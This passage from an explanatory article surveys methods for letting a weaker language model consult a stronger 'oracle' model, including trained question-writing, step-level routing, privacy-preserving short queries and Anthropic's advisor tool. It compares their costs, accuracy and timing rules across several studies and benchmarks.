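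The replies didn't simply contain the answers. When the untrained model had to answer without thinking, adding one of the replies raised its accuracy only from 10.20% to 12.16%. The policy also didn't depend much on the particular oracles. Replacing all three with GPT-5.6 Luna lowered FLyBy-4B's pass@8 to 43.21%, and replacing them with HY3 lowered it to 43.96%.

Lee and colleagues tested whether FLyBy asks at the right moments by splitting each attempt at 50 problems in two wherever the model made a request. In one branch, the model received the reply. In the other, the request was blocked and the model had to keep thinking until it tried to ask again or had written 512 more tokens. They used the untrained model to estimate the value of the resulting states. Asking raised the estimated value by 5.30 percentage points on average, while more thinking brought almost no improvement. This is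 direct evidence that the requests came where a little more thinking helped little, but 512 tokens is a small fraction of the 16,384 that the model may write for each problem.

All these results come from problems that the untrained model usually fails to solve, so they don't show how often FLyBy would ask unnecessarily on the easier questions that make up much of an ordinary workload.

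## Writing the question and limiting what it costs

A weaker model that decides to ask must also decide what to show the oracle. If it sends everything it has written so far, as some tools for long agent tasks do, the oracle can use every detail and may spot mistakes that the weaker model missed. But the developer pays for every token the oracle reads, and any private data in the text leaves the organization. A short question, like the ones FLyBy sends at each of its three priced depths, is cheap and exposes little, but the oracle can't use anything it leaves out.

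Take a problem of 200 tokens with a solution of 3,000 tokens, and suppose that each token the oracle writes costs six times as much as one it reads:

| What the weaker model sends | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short question | 150 | 200 | 1,350 |
| The problem and all 3,000 tokens of working, once | 3,200 | 200 | 4,400 |
| The problem and the working so far, at five points | 8,500 | 250 | 10,000 |

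In the last row, the oracle writes five steps of 50 tokens, after 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 tokens of working. It writes little more than in the other rows, but it has to read the beginning of the solution five times. For a problem of length $x$, a solution of length $L$ and $k$ evenly spread steps of $m$ tokens, the cost is about

$$k\left(x+\frac{L}{2}+6m\right).$$

A harder problem tends to have a longer solution and need more of these steps. If the length and the number of steps both double, the cost rises by a factor of 3.5, to 35,000. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) also notes that the cost of a step can depend on the preceding text as well as the model.

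A discount for text that the provider has already processed would narrow the difference. If repeated text were billed at a tenth of the usual price, the five steps would cost 4,780, still three and a half times as much as the short question.

### Switching models step by step

Switching can be worthwhile because one wrong step can ruin an otherwise good solution. In *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a separate scoring model checks each step the weaker model writes. If the score is too low, the oracle rewrites that step and the weaker model continues from there. With Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) as the weaker model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the oracle, a simple threshold on the score recovered 95% of the performance gap on MATH-500. The oracle wrote 25% of the tokens it would have written alone, and a trained policy needed only 17%.

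The trained policy applies the gain rule to a single step by also using the scores of earlier steps, since rewriting the latest step helps little if the solution went wrong much earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues count only the tokens that the oracle writes. They reason that a developer who runs both models can have the oracle read the text as the weaker model writes it, so it needn't reread everything at each switch. In a test of this setup, models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters together took 6 to 12 seconds per problem, compared with 17 for the larger one alone. But the main experiments use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a paid service that also charges for reading, so a customer would save less than the token counts suggest.

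STEER, the method in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), needs no scoring model. It averages the weaker model's highest raw token scores over each step and fits two overlapping bell curves to these averages, one for confident steps and one for unconfident ones. If the current step probably belongs to the unconfident group, the oracle writes the next one. On three sets of mathematics problems, combining Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters matched the larger model's average accuracy of 44.9% with 18% less computation. The best-known result, from a different pair of models on AIME problems, is "+20% accuracy" with 48% less computation. The 20% is a relative gain, from 8.3% to 10.0%, or about two more problems out of 120.

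Kim and colleagues measured what TRIM and STEER would cost if reading a token were priced at one sixth of writing one. With TRIM's simple threshold, the oracle read up to 39 tokens for each one it wrote, so reading made up as much as 87% of the cost. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 made the oracle rewrite more steps and multiplied the cost by 3.2 to 3.7. Reading was also a large share of STEER's cost, though smaller than for TRIM. Kim and colleagues didn't test TRIM's trained policies, which use the oracle less.

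### Small models ask badly without training

A short question avoids these reading costs, but the weaker model has to write a good one. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues gave untrained Llama and Qwen models a tool for consulting an oracle and told them that the oracle would see only their question. They tested the models on mathematics and programming problems of varying difficulty.

The models often asked less as problems got harder. For the Qwen model that was later trained, the rank correlation between a problem's difficulty and how often the model asked was −0.32, where 1 would mean that it always asked more often about harder problems and 0 would mean no relation. On problems where a model chose to ask, it was often less accurate than in matching runs without the tool.

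Many of the questions were impossible to answer. In one problem, Theo buys a pen for $2 and some paper whose price depends on the price of the pen. Llama asked the oracle, "What is the cost of the pen?" The problem gave the price, but the question didn't, so the oracle couldn't answer. In another, 20 students scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. Qwen asked for the sum of all the scores in the class but didn't include any of them.

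A model can't learn when asking helps until its questions are useful, so Kim and colleagues train in three stages. They allow one request per problem.

### Learning whether to ask

The first stage needs no oracle. The weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, attempts each training problem 16 times alone. If $\hat p(x)$ is the share of successful attempts, the problem counts as needing help when

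$$\hat p(x)\le \frac{12}{16}.$$

During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward of 1 if it asks about a problem with this label or doesn't ask about one without it, and 0 otherwise. The label applies to the whole problem, so the model can choose when to ask.

This target measures need but ignores the gain from asking, so, like the low-confidence rule, it also teaches the model to ask about problems that neither model can solve. Sampling also makes the label noisy near the threshold. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 80%, there is a 40% chance that it will succeed 12 or fewer times and the problem will be labeled as needing help.

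### Learning what to ask

In the second stage, a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model learns to write the questions. It reads the problem and the unfinished solution, then writes a private analysis of what is missing, a question, and an instruction about the length of the reply. The oracle sees only the last two. Its reward is

$$R=G(q)\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|z|<b\,\bigr]\cdot r,$$

where $G(q)$ is 1 if a judge model finds that the question $q$ makes sense without further context, $|z|$ is the length of the reply, $b$ is the limit on that length, and $r$ is 1 if the weaker model's final answer is right. Because the three parts are multiplied, a vague question earns nothing even if the answer turns out right, and neither does a perfect question that draws too long a reply.

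The separate instruction is needed because even a narrow question can draw a long explanation. For the short question in the first table, the reply accounts for 1,200 of the 1,350 units, and a reply of 2,000 tokens would raise the total to 12,150. Kim and colleagues trained one question writer for each of six limits, from 512 to 16,384 tokens.

Question writers usually requested replies much shorter than the token limit. In mathematics, a typical instruction was to reply in five to seven lines when the limit was 512 tokens, and to stay within 150 tokens when it was 1,024. This leaves a margin for oracles that exceed the requested length. In one AIME problem about an 11-sided polygon, the question writer asked for 10 to 15 lines, but the reply reached the 2,048-token limit and broke off in the middle of a formula. The weaker model still got the right answer by solving the equation the oracle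 had set up.

The limit also changed what the writers asked. With small limits, they more often turned the difficulty into a smaller problem, while with large ones they increasingly sent the original problem. The reward doesn't discourage this as long as the reply fits, so a generous limit can turn a consultation into handing over the whole problem.

Some of the best questions included results the weaker model had already derived. One problem asked for $r^2+s^2$, where $r$ and $s$ are the parallel sides of an isosceles trapezoid with an area of 72 and an inscribed circle of radius 3. The weaker model included its result that $r+s=24$ in the question, so the oracle needed only the trapezoid's height and the Pythagorean theorem to reach 504.

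A tight limit on the length of guidance can reduce accuracy somewhat. *Tandem* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model guided by a 32-billion-parameter one. Even 200 tokens of guidance helped substantially, and accuracy generally rose as the guidance got longer, until the pair beat the larger model alone.

*Socratic Students* (2025) describes another way to train a student model to write questions. The student, or a stronger model, proposes several questions at the same point in a conversation. The teacher answers each one, and the student attempts the original problem several times with each answer. Training makes the student more likely to write the question that led to the most success and less likely to write the others. This directly measures how useful each question is, but every candidate requires a reply from the teacher and several attempts by the student.

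### Using the reply

In the third stage of Kim and colleagues' training, the weaker model works with the finished question writer and the oracle. If only right answers earned a reward, it might start asking about everything. The reward therefore changes at the moment of the request:

| Part of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before the request, or the whole attempt if there is none | 1 for following the label, plus 0.2 for a right answer |
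| After the request | 1 for a right answer |

The bonus of 0.2 is too small to outweigh the label. On a problem without the label, asking gives up 1 and gains at most 0.2, so it isn't worthwhile even with an infallible oracle. On a problem with the label, asking is worthwhile even if the oracle doesn't help, so the finished policy is still based on need.

In mathematics, this stage hardly changed accuracy, but it reduced requests by 35% to 40% on fairly easy problems and by only about 3% on the hardest. In programming, it raised accuracy substantially, especially with large reply limits. This is probably because a reply to a mathematics question is often close to the final answer, whereas the weaker model still has to turn advice about an algorithm into a working program.

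### What the training achieved

After training, the correlation between a problem's difficulty and how often the model asked for help was 0.75. The model asked for help with 20% of the problems in MATH-500 and 85% of those in AIME. A stricter label, which counted a problem as needing help only if the model had solved it in 4 or fewer of 16 attempts, gave a similar correlation of 0.72.

The model also tended to ask earlier on harder mathematics problems, although the reward didn't depend on timing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model works until it gets stuck, which happens sooner on a hard problem. In programming, timing depended little on difficulty. The model almost always wrote a complete program before asking, perhaps because it can judge a finished program more easily than it can write a correct one.

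Kim and colleagues plotted accuracy against token fees on mathematics and programming problems. Their system generally did better than FrugalGPT, AutoMix, RouteLLM, STEER and TRIM at similar costs, most clearly at low and moderate budgets. The results were similar when they varied the price of output from 1 to 16 times the price of input. STEER did about as well as their system on easy programming problems but worse on harder ones, as expected given the cost of rereading. They left TRIM out of the programming comparison because its scoring model works only for mathematics.

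The system could beat the perfect router on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, partly because it combines the work of both models and probably also because consultations are cheaper than hand-overs. Handing over a problem for a full solution of 2,000 tokens costs 12,150, as much as nine short consultations at 1,350 each. If each consultation raises the chance of success by 0.20, nine of them add 1.8 right answers on average, while one hand-over can add at most one. The advantage should therefore shrink once the budget is large enough to hand over every problem the oracle can solve.

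### Changing the oracle

Kim and colleagues trained the weaker model with a compressed version of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the oracle, then replaced the oracle with models from the GLM, Gemma, DeepSeek and MiMo families without further training. When the new oracles answered directly, the weaker model generally kept much of its improvement over working alone, although the balance of cost and accuracy varied by oracle.

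Oracles that reason at length were more of a problem, because they can reach the reply limit before they answer. The weaker model usually still benefited if it received the unfinished reasoning, as in the polygon problem, but accuracy could fall substantially if the reasoning stayed hidden. The worst case would be a service that charges for reasoning but doesn't show it, since the developer could pay for the whole limit and get no advice. Turning the reasoning off or raising the limit should help, but a higher limit raises the cost.

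A developer could get better results by training the model with the same oracle it will later consult, but this requires a very large number of paid requests. Kim and colleagues also warn that a short question may leave out necessary details on tasks with a long context, where those details can be scattered over many pages.

### Keeping private data out of the request

Short questions also expose less private data. In Kim and colleagues' test with invented passwords and keys, the finished program had to print the secret in response to a certain input, so the weaker model needed the secret but the oracle didn't. They compared several ways of protecting it:

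| Method | Accuracy | Runs that exposed a secret | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 10.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Whole problem goes to the oracle | 40.4% | 100% | 31,497 |
| Two scanners look for secrets, and flagged problems stay with the weaker model | 31.9% | 63.1% | 22,547 |
| Weaker model removes secrets, then the rest goes to the oracle | 41.7% | 54.1% | 33,072 |
| Short questions | 34.8% | 5.6% | 5,059 |
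| Short questions, trained to leave out secrets | 34.1% | 0.1% | 4,967 |

The scanners and the untrained filter missed many secrets, which were then sent out with the rest of the problem. Even without special training, short questions seldom contained a secret, because the oracle didn't need it to explain the algorithm. For the last row, Kim and colleagues multiplied the question writer's reward by a fourth factor, which is 0 if the question contains a secret. The protection also has to work for new kinds of secret. About 41% of the test problems with secrets used a type of secret or a wording that hadn't appeared in training.

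In the table, ordinary short questions closed 82% of the gap between the weaker model and the oracle for 16% of the oracle's cost. Part of that gap comes from handling the secrets correctly, and on the problems without secrets, the short questions closed 59% of the gap.

This was a fairly easy test of privacy, because the secrets had nothing to do with the advice and a secret counted as exposed only if its exact text appeared in the request. In *Learning to Seek Help*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) study personal details that are part of the question. They rewrote ordinary factual questions to include invented facts about a user. In one example, the task is to say where the user's cousin lives, which is the place Kevin's family goes to in the user's favourite film, *Home Alone 2*. The weaker model, which runs on the user's own device, can protect the user by asking the oracle only where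 the family goes in the film.

The weaker model can exchange several messages with the oracle, which either answers or asks for missing details. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted output, the reward is

$$R=r-f-\alpha\,\ell-\beta\,e.$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer, $f$ is 1 if the oracle had to ask for details, and $\ell$ is 1 if a judge model finds private information in a request. $e$ is 1 if the weaker model asked about something it could have answered alone. On other questions, $e$ is the share of the permitted exchanges that it used. If four exchanges are allowed and $\beta=0.4$, each one lowers the reward by 0.10 on these questions, and the gain rule applies with that penalty. Unlike the label in Kim and colleagues' first stage, this reward discourages the model from asking when the oracle is unlikely to help.

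Private information reached the oracle in 0.26% of cases with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.08% with the 8-billion-parameter one. PAPILLON, an earlier system that always has the small model rewrite the question once before sending it, exposed private information in 33% and 24% of cases with the same models. Removing the privacy penalty from training raised exposure by about 10 percentage points without improving accuracy on these questions. However, the judge considered each request separately, and several harmless requests could together reveal something about a user.

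### How the two models' abilities change the exchange

Zeng and colleagues also varied the weaker model and the oracle. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the oracle, accuracy rose as follows:

| Weaker model | Alone | With the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 17.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.4% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 25.8% | 43.1% |

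The oracle alone was right 42.5% of the time. With help, the larger model in each family did better than the smaller one, but it gained no more from the help.

Among the small models, the stronger ones asked slightly less. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter version used 0.04 more exchanges per question and the smallest Llama used 0.14 more. Size isn't the only cause, because both Llama models tended to ask more than the Qwen models. Zeng and colleagues suspect that training left the Llama models with too little confidence in their own answers.

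Very small models may not learn to ask. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters so rarely wrote a valid request that training had almost nothing to reward, and it ended up performing no better than it did without help. Such a model first needs supervised examples of how to write a request, as in RelayLLM's warm-up.

The 4-billion-parameter model used 0.10 fewer exchanges per question with the stronger 235-billion-parameter oracle than with a 70-billion-parameter one. It tended to split a question into parts and ask the weaker oracle about each one, but more often asked the stronger oracle everything at once.

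The trained models also worked with an oracle that wasn't used in their training. Replacing the 235-billion-parameter oracle with the stronger Qwen3-Max raised accuracy by about 3 points for both Qwen models, but the number of exchanges hardly changed. The weaker model seems to learn during training how much its oracle can handle in one exchange, and it doesn't adjust to a better one. A developer who upgrades the oracle therefore gets better answers without retraining, but may keep paying for exchanges that the new oracle doesn't need.

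Letting the oracle ask for details probably helped as well. The 4-billion-parameter model got 38.3% of answers right with this kind of feedback and 35.5% with Router-R1, which uses the oracle only as a source of answers. But this helps only if the weaker model responds sensibly to the feedback. In one failure, the 8-billion-parameter model asked who directed the 2005 film *Runaway*, and the oracle replied that it was uncertain and needed more context. The weaker model guessed the director's name instead of supplying context, then based its next question on the guess. The oracle replied, and the final answer was wrong.

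## Advisor tools for long agent tasks

Anthropic's advisor tool, launched on April 9, 2026 and still in beta, lets a weaker model consult a stronger one without writing a question, which removes the risk of a badly written one. The tool suits long agent tasks, such as repairing software or doing web research, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools like a search engine or a command line. Most of the steps are routine, but a bad plan at the start can waste all of them.

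### One call, step by step

In the example from Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, a Sonnet model has to write a Go program that shares jobs among several workers and shuts down cleanly. The developer has listed a stronger model, such as Opus, among Sonnet's tools as an advisor. Sonnet writes that it will consult the advisor, then makes an empty tool call.

Anthropic's server pauses Sonnet and sends the oracle the full transcript. This includes the developer's instructions, the descriptions of all tools, every earlier message and tool result, and whatever Sonnet has written so far in its current reply. The oracle has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test. It thinks and then writes its advice, which here is to stop accepting new jobs, then wait for the running ones to finish. The server discards the thinking and adds the advice to the conversation, and Sonnet resumes.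 If the call fails, for example because the oracle is overloaded, Sonnet receives an error message and continues without advice.

The weaker model therefore decides only when to ask. It can still direct the oracle to a particular doubt by writing it down just before the call, because the oracle sees that text too. The oracle also receives any private data in the transcript, but both models run at the same provider, so no additional company receives it.

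When the oracle is one of the newest Opus models, the weaker model receives its advice in plain text, but the developer sees only an encrypted version. The developer therefore can't check the advice for errors or see whether the weaker model followed it. Opus 4.8 still returns advice the developer can read.

### Other developers' designs

The coding agent Amp had a tool called "oracle" when its main model was Sonnet 4. According to Amp's *Oracle*, the tool ran OpenAI's o3 as a separate, read-only agent. Amp did not strongly promote the tool in the main model's instructions, to avoid extra cost and delay. GPT-5 later replaced o3 and, according to Amp's *GPT-5 Oracle*, complements Sonnet partly because it was trained differently. Amp found GPT-5 less likely than Sonnet to push a task through to the end, so it worked better as an adviser than as the main agent. The current version of Amp uses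 a reviewing agent when the user says "ask the oracle", or on its own initiative.

OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, has an advisor tool in which the weaker model writes the advisor's prompt, which brings back the risk of a badly written question. Any model can advise any other, including in pairs that Anthropic's tool doesn't allow, such as a Gemini model consulting Claude. A developer can also offer a choice of several named advisors. Krohn, in *The Open-Weight 2.8-Trillion Parameter Competing at the Frontier*, dates the tool to June 2026 and mentions a 67-fold difference in price per token between a budget model and a frontier advisor. At that ratio, a 1,600-token reply from the advisor costs as much as about 107,000 tokens from the budget model.

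Anthropic requires the oracle to be at least as capable as the model it advises. Its *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, which covers the version in its coding program Claude Code, suggests pairing Opus with Opus when an independent check matters more than cost. An equally capable oracle might judge the work more strictly than the model that did it, because it receives the transcript as quoted text, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are less biased towards answers that don't appear as their own.

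### What a call costs

Anthropic charges for each model's tokens at that model's own rates. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, lists these prices for August 2026:

| Model | Reading a million tokens | Writing a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 |
| Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 |
| Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |

The newest model on sale to the general public, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, costs $8 and $40.

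In a sample bill for one short request in Anthropic's documentation, the weaker model wrote 531 tokens, while the oracle read 823 and wrote 1,612. At the prices for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the weaker model's work would cost 0.9 cents and the consultation 4.4 cents. The tool is therefore a poor choice for a single short question, and Anthropic advises against using it for one because there is nothing to plan.

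The advice usually has 400 to 700 tokens, but the oracle's thinking raises the billed total to between 1,400 and 1,800. On hard reasoning problems the total was much higher, unless the developer set a cap on each reply:

| Cap | Average length of a reply | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,200 to 5,900 tokens | – |
| 2,048 tokens | 630 to 840 tokens | About 0% |
| 1,024 tokens | 370 to 480 tokens | About 10% |

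The average stays well below the cap because the server gives the oracle a count of its remaining tokens. Anthropic detected no loss of accuracy with either cap, but it ran only 40 problems per setting, so it could easily have missed a loss of 10 points.

In a long task, the oracle's largest cost is usually reading the transcript. Anthropic says it is the length of the reply, which is true only while the transcript is short. Reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, so a reply of 1,600 tokens costs the same as reading 8,000, and the transcript of a long task soon exceeds that. Suppose the weaker model consults Opus 5 as its oracle three times, when the transcript has 40,000, 80,000 and 120,000 tokens, and each reply has 1,600 tokens. Opus 5 reads 240,000 tokens for $1.20 and writes 4,800 for $0.12.

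Caching can reduce the larger figure. The provider stores the text the oracle has already read. It charges 25% more than the usual price for new text and a tenth of the usual price for stored text. If each call comes within five minutes of the last, reading costs $0.81 instead of $1.20. Anthropic recommends caching only when a conversation will include three or more calls. In Claude Code, the oracle reads the whole transcript at full price on every call.

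A developer can also limit how many times the weaker model can call the advisor while it works on one user message. Further calls return an error, and the weaker model continues alone. There is no built-in limit for a whole conversation, so a developer who wants one has to count the calls and remove the tool when the limit is reached. Anthropic offers no limit in Claude Code, where users can only ask the model to consult more or less often.

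### How advice can lower the total

An agent rereads its growing conversation at every step, so later steps cost more than earlier ones. If each step adds the same amount of text, the agent reads 820 times that amount over 40 steps and 465 times over 30 steps, which is 43% less. Advice that prevents ten wasted steps can therefore save more than it costs. The consultation price is then negative, and by the gain rule asking would be worthwhile even if it didn't raise the chance of success.

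At launch, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as the oracle scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The benchmark consists of 300 software repairs in nine programming languages, so the gain is about eight more repairs.

The footnotes weaken this comparison. Sonnet alone ran with thinking on, whereas the pair ran with Sonnet's thinking off and with coding instructions written by Anthropic. Turning thinking off can save money without any advice, and the instructions may have improved the score. To isolate the effect of the advice, Anthropic would have had to run Sonnet alone with the same settings as the pair.

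Better evidence for the saving comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Thinking was off in every run, and neither pair used the special instructions. Anthropic again found that Sonnet scored higher and cost less with the advisor than alone.

The largest gain at launch was on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. Haiku 4.5 answered 19.7% correctly alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. Neither run used thinking or the coding instructions, so the advice probably caused the gain. Consulting Opus made Haiku more expensive, but the pair cost 85% less per question than Sonnet 4.6 alone, which scored about 58%. The pair cost about a fifth as much as Sonnet per correct answer.

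The pair also did far better than randomly mixing Haiku and Sonnet would have. Even if Haiku were free, 15% of Sonnet's cost would pay for sending only 15% of the questions to Sonnet, and the resulting score would be about 25%.

### Less to gain as the models converge

Anthropic states that an advisor helps less as the weaker model's ability approaches the oracle's. The BrowseComp results fit this. *Advisor-Executor Dynamic Delivers Adaptive Planning*, a summary of the launch, gives Sonnet's scores as 58.1% alone and 60.4% with the advisor. That is a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 21.5 for Haiku with the same oracle. Part of the difference may come from the coding instructions that Sonnet received with the advisor, even though the task was web research.

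Lee and colleagues found that larger models make better use of the same hint, but they also have fewer failures to correct. Haiku 4.5 is strong enough to act on a plan from Opus, and it had room to improve because it was failing four questions in five.

A wider gap between the models leaves more to gain, though the oracle may also be dearer. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as the oracle on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Krohn gives these figures for 482 tasks:

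| System | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | Just over 75% | $0.75 |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as oracle | 84% | $1.40 |
| Fable 5 alone | 92% | Over $2 |

Here the advisor nearly doubled the cost instead of lowering it, although Sonnet consulted Fable 5 only about once per task. If the cost of running Sonnet stayed the same, each consultation cost about 65 cents. At Fable 5's prices, that pays for reading 57,000 tokens and writing 1,600, so most of the cost probably came from reading the transcript.

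Anthropic's *Claude models explained* presents the result as a score within 10% of Fable 5's at 63% of the price, but the result suggests that consulting Fable 5 was hardly better than sending it whole tasks at random. Sonnet 5 alone already reaches about 82% of Fable 5's score at 34% of the price. If 63% of the price is $1.40, Fable 5 alone costs about $2.22 per task. A company could then send a random 44% of its tasks to Fable 5 and the rest to Sonnet 5, spend the same $1.40 per task and solve about 82.5% of all its tasks. The advisor setup scored about 1.5 points higher, which is less than the standard error of 1.7 points for a score on 482 tasks.

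The stronger model can also delegate to weaker ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a system in which Fable 5 plans the work and gives parts of it to several Sonnet 5 agents. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, the system achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of its cost. Web research may be easier to divide into separate parts than software repair, so these figures don't show that the arrangement is better in general.

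Another alternative is to run the stronger model at a lower effort setting, which reduces how much it thinks and how often it uses tools. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Fable 5.1 answered about 53% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam at low effort for $0.30 each, and about 61% at maximum effort for $2.23. A weaker model that consults the stronger one may therefore cost less than the stronger model at full effort but more than the stronger model at low effort.

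### Reminders and rules about when to ask

Without instructions, the weaker models often consult the advisor too rarely, especially on coding tasks. Anthropic therefore supplies instructions for when to consult it. The model should first look around, for example by finding the relevant files, and then consult the advisor before writing anything. It should also do so when errors keep recurring, when it is considering a new approach, and when the task seems finished. It should save its work before that last call, because the session might end during the wait. These instructions lead to two or three calls per task. Sowietzki and colleagues tested consultation at similar moments, using a separate controller.

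Anthropic also tried a short reminder. If the model hadn't consulted the oracle in its first step, a message before the second step pointed this out and suggested asking now if the task involved a difficult design decision or a possible failure that the model hadn't ruled out. A stricter version, a standing rule, required a consultation before the first change to any file, however small. The table shows how these changes affected the share of tasks solved:

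| Weaker model and task | Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Reminder before the second step | About +7 |
| Sonnet | Same reminder | None measurable |
| Opus | Same reminder | Slightly negative |
| Tasks where the first call normally came at step 7 or later | Same reminder | −3 to −4 |
| Haiku 4.5, coding | Mandatory call | About +7.5 |
| Haiku 4.5, web research | Mandatory call | About −4 |
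| Opus, tasks on which it asked too rarely | Mandatory call | +7 to +10 |
| Opus, mixed tasks | Mandatory call | About 0 |

A reminder to consult the advisor raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7 points, so Haiku had been missing cases where advice would help. On coding tasks, a rule that ignored Haiku's judgement about when to consult did better than that judgement, but the same rule hurt performance in web research. Advice had doubled Haiku's score on BrowseComp, so the harm probably came from extra or badly timed calls. Lowering the threshold for consulting on all tasks wouldn't fix this, because Haiku needs to consult more often on coding tasks but not in web research.

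With the reminder, Sonnet consulted the oracle immediately in 74% of attempts, compared with 98% for Haiku. Sonnet's success rate didn't change, so the extra calls cost money without helping on average. Opus did slightly worse when reminded, which suggests that it had mostly been right not to ask. The stronger models thus seem better at judging when they need help, and the model with the most to gain from advice is the worst at asking for it. Kim and colleagues found something similar in their untrained small models, which often asked less as problems got harder.

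Opus also sometimes misjudges when to ask. The mandatory call helped it considerably on tasks where it had been asking too rarely, but made it ask needlessly on tasks whose first step required no planning, and the two effects cancelled out.

A plausible explanation for the loss from early reminders is that the transcript contains little besides the assignment at the second step of a long task, so the oracle has almost nothing to work with. The early call can also replace a later one that the model would have made once it understood the problem. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and tasks on which models first ask at step 7 may differ in other ways. Anthropic advises developers to measure when the first call normally happens and to send the reminder only after that point.

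These are the company's internal tests. Among the timing results, it gives a sample size only for the web research loss, which was measured on 1,266 questions. At that size, 4 points is about two standard errors, so the loss is probably real.

### Cases the weaker model doesn't recognise as hard

Lehrburger, who works at Anthropic, tested the advisor on ten invented car insurance claims. The model had to approve each claim, deny it, pass it to a supervisor or refer it to the fraud unit, following a long manual. Each system went through the ten claims twice:

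| System | Right out of ten, two runs | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 and 4 | 1.9 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 as oracle | 9 and 7 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9 and 8 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 as oracle | 8 and 8 | 6.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 10 and 10 | 5.0 cents |
| Opus 5, low effort | 10 and 10 | 12.1 cents |

Advice helped Haiku, but Haiku and its advisor together cost more than twice as much as Sonnet 5 at medium effort, which got every claim right without help. Much of the cost comes from the manual, which together with the tool descriptions is about 13,000 tokens long. It costs 6.5 cents for Opus 5 to read them once, which is more than the cost of a whole claim with Sonnet 5.

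The weaker models decided claims correctly when they consulted the oracle. Their errors were in borderline cases that they decided without asking. In one claim, the fraud record looks clean at first, but there is a note that the score needs recalculating. A model that overlooks the note has no reason to ask for help, because the claim then looks easy. Sonnet 5 got this claim wrong in one of its two runs with the advisor.

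The sample is tiny, and Lehrburger recommends at least fifty cases and five runs before making a real decision. But the failure follows from the design, because a model that decides when to ask can get help only with difficulties it has noticed. Lehrburger concludes that the tool works best when an easy-to-check outside signal triggers the consultation, such as a payout above a certain amount or a fraud score within a certain range.

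## Letting a separate controller decide when to consult

Waiting for doubt to appear later in a task may not help when a model overlooks a difficulty, as Lehrburger's weaker models did. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) stopped software repairs at three points and had the same model estimate the chance of success. GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident as the work went on, but by about the same amount whether the repair succeeded or failed. Asking for help whenever confidence dropped would have wasted many requests.

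A developer can instead trigger consultations with observable events, such as a failed test or a stalled plan. NVIDIA's *Stage-Router Routing* describes a product that uses recent tool results to pick a model for each turn and always switches to the more capable one after a critical error. ARIA, the controller that Sowietzki and colleagues built, learns from finished runs which events justify a consultation.

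### Three moments and 24 situations

ARIA runs on top of an agent system described in *Magentic-One* (2024). A coordinating model plans the task, instructs the agents that do the work and chooses which agent acts next. It also keeps checking whether the task is complete and whether the agents are repeating themselves. ARIA can call the oracle before each instruction, after a stall and just before delivery. The coordinating model puts the advice into its next instruction or, after a stall, uses it to make a new plan. If the oracle finds the work off track just before delivery, the system allows one more round of revision.

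The oracle reads the task and the full transcript but can't use tools. Some self-assessment remains, because the coordinating model still judges whether the work has stalled or finished.

At each moment, ARIA reduces the whole history to three facts:

| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Progress | First moment, second or third, later, just before delivery |
| Latest result | None yet, no error, error |
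| Earlier advice | No, yes |

This gives $4\times3\times2=24$ situations. In software tasks, an error is something like a crash message or a failed test. Only the latest step that ran something counts, so an error disappears from the record once the weaker model has repaired it. A program can also run without an error and still solve the wrong problem.

### Learning from finished runs

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, each request lowers a run's return (1 for success, 0 for failure) by a price of 0.0295. A run that succeeds after three requests therefore returns

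$$G=1-3\times0.0295=0.912,$$

and a run that fails after three requests returns −0.088. Each decision is charged only for requests from that moment on. In the successful run, the first request gets a value of 0.912, the second 0.941 and the third 0.971.

Sowietzki and colleagues based the price on what they spent. A request cost 4.9 cents on average, and consulting at every moment cost 16.6 cents per task. They set that 16.6 cents equal to a tenth of a solved task, which values a solved task at about $1.66.

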